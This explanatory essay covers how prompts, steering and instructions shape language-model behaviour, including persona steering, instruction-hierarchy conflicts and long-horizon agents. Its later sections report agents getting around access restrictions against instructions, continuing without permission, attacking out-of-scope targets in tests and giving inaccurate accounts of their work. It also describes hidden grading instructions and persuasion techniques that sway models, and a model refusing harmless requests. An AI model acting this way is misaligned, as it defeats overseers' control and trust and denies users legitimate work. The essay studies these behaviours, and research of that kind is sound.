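The *crossover point* is the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than the alternative. The log-odds are zero there, so

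N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With made-up numbers, four measurements are enough to find the four constants:

- With no examples and no steering, the model gives the persona's answer 1.8% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.018/0.982) = −4, so b = −4.
- With no examples and steering of strength 1, it does so 4.7% of the time. The log-odds are −3, so a = 1.
- With 4 examples and no steering, it does so 11.9% of the time. The log-odds are −2, so the examples added 2.
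- With 16 examples and no steering, it does so 50% of the time. The log-odds are 0, so the examples added 4.

Four times as many examples gave twice as much evidence, so the evidence grows as the square root of N. That makes α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The formula gives forecasts for combinations that nobody has tried. For example, the crossover should come at (4 − 2)² = 4 examples with steering of strength 2, and at (4 + 1)² = 25 examples with steering of strength −1, away from the persona.

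| Examples | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% |
| 9 | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% |
| 16 | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 25 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The same amount of evidence has very different effects depending on the model's starting probability. Without steering, the first 4 examples raise the probability by about 10 points, while going from 9 examples to 16 raises it by 23. This helps explain why a persona can seem to appear suddenly in a long prompt, even when the evidence for it builds up smoothly.

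### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that models normally avoid: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions asking whether the model would say a particular statement, such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the rest, so a model couldn't match the persona by always agreeing.

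The prompts contained 0 to 128 examples, all answered as the persona would answer them. For each number of examples and each steering strength, Bigelow and colleagues drew 100 random sequences of examples and averaged the probability of the persona's answer to a new question. For each model and persona, they fit the four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 numbers of examples and 29 steering strengths.

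They then tested the formula by leaving out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitting the constants to the rest, and forecasting the missing results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between forecast and measured probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. For the crossover points it was 0.97. Two other small models gave similar results, although the crossover forecasts were a little worse for one of them, at 0.91. The formula also fitted a task in which the examples swapped the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative" (0.96), and personas that were more natural for the model to begin with, such as an interest in science (0.87).

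These correlations are less impressive than they sound. Most of the probabilities go from near 0 to near 1 as the number of examples grows, so a formula that puts the crossover in about the right place will correlate highly with the data even if its intermediate probabilities are fairly inaccurate. A correlation also doesn't give the size of a typical error. The forecasts of crossover points are more impressive because someone could use them directly to decide how many examples to include.

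The forecasts were also for new steering strengths with the same model and persona, so they don't show that anyone could predict the crossover for a new persona without first running the model. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, the persona took hold after only a few examples, much sooner than in the smaller models. The formula still fitted, with a correlation of 0.98, but Bigelow and colleagues had to measure its constants again.

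The formula works only within a limited range of steering strengths. When Bigelow and colleagues steered much harder, the model's answers moved towards an even split between "Yes" and "No", however many examples the prompt contained. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. They also fitted the formula to averages over many sequences, so it doesn't predict how a model will respond to one particular list of examples.

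### The same answers from different states

Bigelow and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that examples and steering both work by changing the model's "belief" in a concept. But Mishra and colleagues found that a prompt could reproduce a steered model's answer without reproducing its hidden states, so similar behaviour doesn't imply similar internal states.

Two hidden states can give the same probabilities for some answers and different probabilities for others. In the toy model, the prompt "casual greet formal" and the prompt "greet" with steering towards "formal" give "Hello" the same probability when "Hey" is the only alternative. But if we also allow "Bye", the first gives "Bye" a probability of 6.4% and the second 0.2%. Someone who measured only "Hello" and "Hey" would have thought that the prompt and the steering had the same effect.

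This doesn't undermine the forecasts, but it does limit what one can infer from the fit. The formula uses only the number of examples, the steering strength and the measured answers, so it would work just as well if examples and steering took quite different routes through the network, provided their effects on the log-odds of the answer still added up. But two prompts that make a psychopathic "Yes" equally likely might lead to very different replies when the user asks for an essay.

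### Guessing from the prompt alone

The formula needs measurements from earlier runs. It would be much more convenient to read a prompt and know what it will do.

Most advice on prompting consists of forecasts of this kind. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published guides that suggest giving the model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer", on the idea that expert language in the prompt should make expert answers more likely. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models, with 25 trials per question. On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved accuracy for any model, even when the expert's subject matched the question. On a second set of questions, in engineering, law and chemistry, five of the six models showed no significant gain. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, by about 9 points in one case, but its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash,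 didn't.

When given an expert persona from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of about 10.6 of the 25 trials per question, typically on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. A person reading the prompt might have foreseen these refusals, since they follow from taking the role literally, but the advice to assign roles omits this risk.

This evidence is about accuracy on hard factual questions, so a role might still help with tone or point of view. The advice may also have been better when people first gave it. Meincke, who worked on the study, told Knowledge at Wharton that people assumed personas would really help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today".

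Reading a prompt gives better forecasts in other cases. Basil and colleagues also told models to answer as a layperson, a young child or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. These personas often lowered accuracy, and the more ignorant ones tended to lower it more, as most people would probably have predicted. In one exception, the young child persona made Gemini 2.5 Flash almost 10 points more accurate on GPQA Diamond.

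Social psychology has also correctly predicted the direction of a prompt change's effect, though it couldn't have predicted the size. Researchers have long known that appeals to authority, commitment or unity make people more likely to agree to a request. A study summarised in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* tried such techniques on GPT-4o mini, using requests that developers train models to refuse. The model complied 72.0% of the time with these techniques, compared with 33.3% in the control condition.

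*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether language models can forecast the effects of a prompt. The models are given a prompt and slightly altered versions of it, and must predict which ones will get a correct answer. The study concludes that language models can write variations of a prompt but can't judge which are most effective. A person who asks a chatbot to improve a prompt should therefore test the result rather than rely on the chatbot's opinion of it.

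### What makes an effect forecastable

Holtzman and Tan distinguish *prompt engineering*, which tunes a prompt for one situation, from *prompt science*, which looks for regularities in how models respond to prompts. They require prompt science to make claims that a test could refute, such as that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on maths problems. Researchers have tested this phrase more than almost any other, and the results give a good idea of which forecasts hold up.

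An average over many cases is much easier to predict than a single answer. *To CoT or not to CoT?* combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot with maths and logic and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. This is close to a rule that could be applied before running the model, but checking the response for an equals sign requires running it first.

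A forecast also has to specify which measure of accuracy it predicts. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly, using GPQA Diamond. The phrase improved the average accuracy of ordinary models, by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 trials was 17.2% lower with the phrase. Reasoning step by step can help with hard questions and still introduce occasional mistakes on easy ones. Someone who needs the same correct answer every time might therefore do better without the phrase.

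The effect of a change is also easier to forecast if the change goes along a single dimension. Twenty examples are more than ten, and a toddler implies more ignorance than a layperson, so results at a few points can suggest the results between them. "Please" and "I order you" differ in politeness, but their effects on individual questions didn't seem to follow politeness. Formats such as a colon, a dash and a blank space have no natural order, so tests of two give little guidance about a third.

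Even along one dimension, a forecast is safest within the range that somebody has tested. Steering is the clearest example, because its effect grows up to a point and then collapses. Changing the model also takes a forecast outside the tested range. With "Think step by step" in the prompt, models trained to reason before they answer gained or lost only about 3% and took 20% to 80% longer to reply. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* notes that prompts which work well with one version of a model may do worse or fail completely with the next.

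Behavior can also improve from one model to another. In about 40,000 trials, researchers at Wharton Generative AI Labs asked models to grade papers that contained hidden instructions meant to raise the grade. The instructions raised GPT-4o mini's scores by nearly 20 points on average but had a negligible effect on most of the leading models in the study. A forecast based on the older model would have been badly wrong for most of the newer ones, though less so for Gemini 3 Pro, which was vulnerable to wordy instructions near the beginning or middle of longer papers.

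When someone chooses a prompt because it scored well on a test, that score tends to overstate how well the prompt will do later. Suppose ten phrases are equally good, and each gives the model a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. If someone tries each phrase once on 198 questions, the best of the ten will score about 55% on average, just by luck. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found signs of a similar bias in published results for embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search. For most of the models, the reported score was above the median score across a range of plausible prompts. Developers may have reported the prompt that worked best without intending to mislead. Testing the winning phrase again on questions that weren't used to choose it would give a fairer forecast.

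## Whether models obey explicit instructions

An instruction like "answer in under 100 words" specifies the desired result, so anyone can measure how reliably models follow it by counting the words in each reply. Most known failures occur when a prompt contains many instructions, when instructions conflict, or when a task goes on for hours.

### Hundreds of instructions at once

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included certain words. Each prompt contained 10 to 500 instructions, and each instruction named one word, such as "customer". A program then searched the report for each word. With 500 instructions, the best model included 68% of the words. The models followed earlier instructions more often than later ones.

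A report could fail an instruction to include a word by leaving it out or by using a different form of it, since "customers" doesn't count as "customer". A human editor would probably forgive a different form.

These results are now out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a blog post from around May 2026, describes a repeat of the test. Three of the original models gave roughly the same results as before, but the newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize built a list of 10,000. GPT 5.5 included 99% of the words when the prompt asked for 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and left out nearly half when the prompt asked for 2,000.

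Some of the newer models failed by not finishing the report rather than by dropping particular instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to answer, apparently because certain combinations of harmless words set off a safety filter. Above 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT 5.5 occasionally stopped partway with a note that the report would be too long.

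Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems and hasn't yet published its full method, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance in a few runs. It is less clear how far the improvement carries over to other instructions. A required word can go anywhere in a report and leaves the rest of the text free, whereas an instruction like "write exactly four paragraphs" or "never use the word 'market'" restricts the whole text.

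### From one rule to all of them

A score of 98% per rule can still mean that many answers break at least one rule. If a prompt has 20 rules, and each holds 98% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

For all 20 to hold 95% of the time, each would have to hold about 99.7% of the time.

Failures on different rules may be positively or negatively correlated. A model that misreads the request may break every rule in the same answer. If all 20 rules always hold or fail together, they all hold 98% of the time. But rules can also compete, so that keeping one makes it harder to keep another, as with a word limit and a long list of required points. If no answer ever breaks more than one rule, the failures add up to 20 × 2% = 40%, and all 20 rules hold only 60% of the time. Without knowing how the failures are related, we can say only that all 20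 rules hold between 60% and 98% of the time.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), Vasileva gave 14 models up to 12 rules at a time and measured φ, the correlation between breaking one rule and breaking another. φ is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. For written text, φ averaged 0.017, so the failures were almost independent. When the models had to pick out objects in a picture according to several rules, φ was 0.89. A model that misperceives the picture is likely to get everything about it wrong.

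The multiplication also assumes that models follow each rule as often in a long list as in a short one, which seems to be wrong. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same: a word count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word, the closing sentence, and no exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. The table shows how often an essay followed every rule.

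| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

If every ten rules had cut Sonnet 5's success by the same factor, it would have followed all 40 rules 0.938⁴ = 77% of the time and all 80 rules 60% of the time. The actual figures are far lower, even though the added rules were the easier kind. Eliav also reports that success on the five fixed rules alone had collapsed once the list reached 80 rules, so the longer list must have made those five harder to follow. Some of the decline may come from the task rather than the model, because dozens of required words have to fit into an essay of limited length. The study is a preprint that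 hasn't gone through peer review.

Differences in scoring and rules can explain why Eliav found models failing completely at 80 rules while Arize found them succeeding at 500 or more. Arize counted the share of words included, while Eliav counted only perfect essays and used more varied rules. Eliav's figures are more relevant to someone who needs every rule to hold.

The more instructions a prompt contains, the less often models follow all of them, and this decline is regular enough to forecast. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested ten older models with up to ten compatible instructions. They fitted a formula to the results for one to nine instructions and used it to predict how often the models would follow all ten, with an average error of 3 percentage points. About 500 samples were enough for such forecasts, so a developer could estimate the reliability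 of a long prompt without testing every combination of rules.

Harada and colleagues also found that a language model was a poor judge of whether answers followed instructions. A program that checked the rules directly counted 57.4% of answers as following all five instructions in a prompt, while GPT-4o counted 81.5%. Language model judges worked well in Hua and colleagues' study, where they had to recognise a correct answer in different words, but a simple program is better at counting sentences or capital letters.

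### The system prompt against the user

All the rules in those tests were compatible. When rules conflict, a model can't obey them all and has to work out which one it should follow. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats resolving such conflicts as a separate ability from instruction-following. Developers usually want the system prompt to take priority over the user's instructions, because it may contain rules that users shouldn't be able to cancel. This order of priority is called the *instruction hierarchy*.

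Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, put one instruction in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message, along with a task such as writing a blog post about Japan. They used six kinds of conflict:

- English or French
- all capital letters or all lowercase
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least 10 sentences or fewer than 5
- including or avoiding certain keywords
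- using the word "like" at least five times or less than twice

Each instruction appeared in the system prompt in half the trials and in the user's message in the other half. The table shows the results for short prompts. The last column is for system prompts that added "You must always follow this constraint".

| Model | Obeyed a single instruction | Obeyed the system prompt in a conflict | With added emphasis |
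|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

Averaged over all the versions of the test, including longer prompts, the models obeyed the system prompt in 9.6% to 45.8% of conflicts.

Even the higher figures aren't evidence of a working hierarchy. A model that always wrote in lowercase would obey the system prompt in half the conflicts about capital letters, because the system prompt required lowercase in half of them. Geng and colleagues found strong preferences of this kind in all six models, which favoured lowercase, answers with more sentences, and avoiding keywords.

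The models also rarely pointed out the conflict. GPT-4o did so in 12% of its answers. In those answers, it obeyed the system prompt 47.9% of the time, the user 0.7% of the time, and neither the rest of the time. Geng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. All six models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial models.

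Besides having a different priority from a user's message, a system prompt comes first, has its own role in the chat software, and often sounds official. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied these features separately in 14 open models while keeping the text of the instructions the same. In one example, up to five sources each asked for a different naming style for data fields, such as "camelCase" or "snake_case", and a program checked which style the model used.

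Position made a large difference, but its direction depended on where the messages were divided. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the answers that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, this fell to between 23% and 63%. A developer who tests two conflicting rules in one message could therefore get the opposite result after moving one of them to another message. (The preference for earlier words that Jaroslawicz and colleagues found also comes from lists in a single message.)

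Putting an instruction in the system message did surprisingly little to make models follow it. When an instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with a later message, every Qwen model usually followed the later message. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to save a file, all 14 models followed an instruction less often when it was in the system message (or its equivalent) than when the same text, labeled with its source, came first in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

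The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained on the instruction hierarchy, did better. When they chose one of the conflicting options, they usually followed the system-level instruction. This suggests that the training works, although gpt-oss and Qwen differ in many other ways.

### Why priority has to be learned

Nothing in a transformer's design makes system prompts more powerful than other text. Chat software marks the start of each message and its role with special tokens. These tokens have embeddings like any others, and the model processes every message with the same weights. The markers let the model distinguish the system prompt from the user's message, but they don't make it obey one over the other.

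Suppose the toy model receives the system message "formal" and the user's message "casual greet". Attention gives all three words equal shares, so "formal" and "casual" cancel out and the probability of "Hello" is 0.5. Now suppose training changes the model so that the last position gives the system's word four times as much attention as each of the others. The shares are then 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the average has a first coordinate of 4/6 − 1/6 = 0.5. The probability of "Hello" rises to 0.881, the same as in the original model when the user writes only "greet".

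Different training could have given the extra attention to the user's word, which would make the probability of "Hello" 0.119. The priority is also limited, since a user who writes "casual" four times cancels the system's "formal" and brings the probability back to 0.5. A real model can follow much more complicated rules than this, but it also has to learn them in training.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI trains for this. The order of priority is system, developer, user and then tools, where the system message comes from the model's provider and the developer message from whoever builds the application. Let B be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions considered so far, and let C be the set that satisfies the next role's instructions. The rule is

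new B = B ∩ C, if any reply belongs to both sets

new B = B, otherwise

For example, if the developer asks for French and the user asks for a joke, the model should tell a joke in French. If the user asks for English, the model should still reply in French. If the user asks for a joke in English, no reply satisfies both the developer and the user, so the formula, read literally, allows the model to ignore the request for a joke as well. Guo and colleagues presumably don't intend this, since they write that the model should ignore the *conflicting* instructions.

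The training tasks are deliberately easy, such as keeping a PIN secret or always including the word "kiwi", so that most failures come from a conflict between the rule and another message, not from the difficulty of the task. A second model writes this message to try to get the first model to break the rule, tests it, and revises it each time the first model doesn't break the rule. A short program checks whether the first model followed the rule and rewards it if it did.

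OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and compared it with the original on 16 tests. On average, the original followed the higher-priority instruction in 84.1% of conflicts, and the retrained model did so in 94.1%. In one set of conversations, written by people trying to cause failures, the rate rose from 84% to 95% for conflicts between system and user instructions but stayed at 86% for conflicts between system and developer instructions. OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one.

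A model can score well on such tests by refusing too much, since a model that never discusses passwords will never reveal one. Guo and colleagues therefore included tasks where the information wasn't secret and a refusal counted as a failure. Training without these tasks gave the model a slightly higher average score for obeying the hierarchy, 95.7%, but lowered its helpfulness score in safety tests from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with these tasks, training made the model slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

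Changing the prompt can make up for some missing training. Repeating the system's instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more obedient but slightly less capable elsewhere. For the retrained model, prompt-based and other added safeguards improved obedience only a little at a higher cost, and some made it less obedient.

Models may also need training on each kind of conflict. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish a task's goal from the constraints on how to do it. They found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals, such as a system prompt instruction to translate the user's message when that message is a request for a poem. Adding such conflicts made models follow the hierarchy better, including on realistic tasks that weren't in the training.

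### When the task goes on for hours

Agents can work for hours, filling the context with files, tool results and their own reasoning. An instruction at the start might then have less effect than it did on the first reply.

The toy model shows one way an instruction could lose its effect. After "formal greet", the probability of "Hello" is 0.881. With nine "greet"s after "formal" it is 0.60, and with 99 it is 0.51. The causal mask keeps the hidden state of "formal" the same, but the share of attention given to "formal" falls from a half to a hundredth. Trained models can avoid this by giving much more attention to some tokens than to others, so experiments are needed to determine whether an instruction loses its effect in them.

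Eliav tested five models' memory by putting facts about an invented world into contexts of different lengths and asking about them. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 38% correctly when the facts were in plain text, but 82% to 87% when they were in other formats. However, recalling a fact when asked is easier than obeying a rule that nobody mentions again.

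OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (long runs of an agent), and that training on this ability helped. It gives no figures, so we can't tell how quickly the effect of an instruction fades or how much the training helped.

The same account describes a model that OpenAI built to work on its own for very long periods. Its task was to improve a method for training a small language model, as part of a public contest. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions and got around restrictions on outside access to do so. Other contestants used its method before OpenAI took the post down.

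The two instructions conflicted, so the model may have followed the wrong one without forgetting the other. OpenAI also writes that earlier models gave up on the public post when they couldn't get past the restrictions. Those models seem to have disobeyed the instruction in the same way until the restrictions stopped them, so judging them only by the results would overstate how obedient they were.

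In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for a similar reason. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

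The model had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. That is plausible, since an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to exceed those limits. But all these reports rely on the same *Wall Street Journal* article, and none gives a failure rate.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, it attacked targets outside the permitted list even though the instructions explicitly ruled them out. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning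 that an action was out of scope, then justified going ahead because the action seemed harmless or because nothing explicitly prohibited it.

In those runs, the model broke the instruction even though its reasoning referred to it. The instruction was therefore still affecting the model's text, so forgetting can't explain the violation. The institute cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

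### The same run without the instruction

It is tempting to conclude from such failures that the instructions did nothing. But a broken rule only shows that the instruction wasn't enough to prevent the behaviour in that run. To find out whether it had an effect, we have to know what would have happened without it. For the instruction to post only to Slack, the effect is

P(public post without the instruction) − P(public post with the instruction)

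Two made-up models show how far this can differ from the failure rate.

| Model | Public posts without the instruction | Public posts with it | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Newer | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

The newer model breaks the rule six times as often, but the instruction has a much larger effect on it. The older model rarely posts in public even without the instruction, perhaps because it usually gives up first. Similarly, the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% in the Security Institute's tests shows that GPT-6 Astra is riskier than GPT-5.6 Sol under those conditions, but it doesn't show that instructions have less effect on GPT-6 Astra. The higher risk matters more to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

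The comparison also identifies cases where the model would have complied without the instruction, perhaps because it tends to write in lowercase. Geng and colleagues checked for such tendencies by putting both conflicting instructions in the user's message, but the simplest way to test a single instruction is to leave it out and see whether the model still does what it asked for.

For a long task, each run should start with the same files, tools, weights and settings, and differ only in whether the prompt contains the instruction. Each version also needs many runs. When OpenAI replayed situations in which its model had misbehaved, it noted that the model might not repeat the action, because of randomness and because OpenAI couldn't recreate the surroundings perfectly. With 100 runs of each version, the 60-point effect in the table would have a standard error of about 5.5 points, so chance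 could hardly explain it. The 5-point effect would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, and confirming it would take many more runs.

Removing the instruction also removes the word "Slack" and shortens the prompt. A third set of runs could replace the instruction with a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "The team uses Slack", to check whether the effect comes from the instruction's meaning or from mentioning Slack. A fourth could keep the instruction but remove the contest's request to post on GitHub. If the public posts then stopped, the conflict between the instruction and the contest's request would be a better explanation than forgetting.

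One result from OpenAI's work on priority training is easy to mistake for a measure of how much a safety policy in the system prompt changes behaviour. With the policy in the prompt, GPT-5-Mini behaved unsafely in 6.6% of cases and the retrained version in 0.7%. Both models had the policy, so the difference measures the effect of the training. Measuring the policy's effect on the retrained model would require comparing that model's behaviour with and without the policy.
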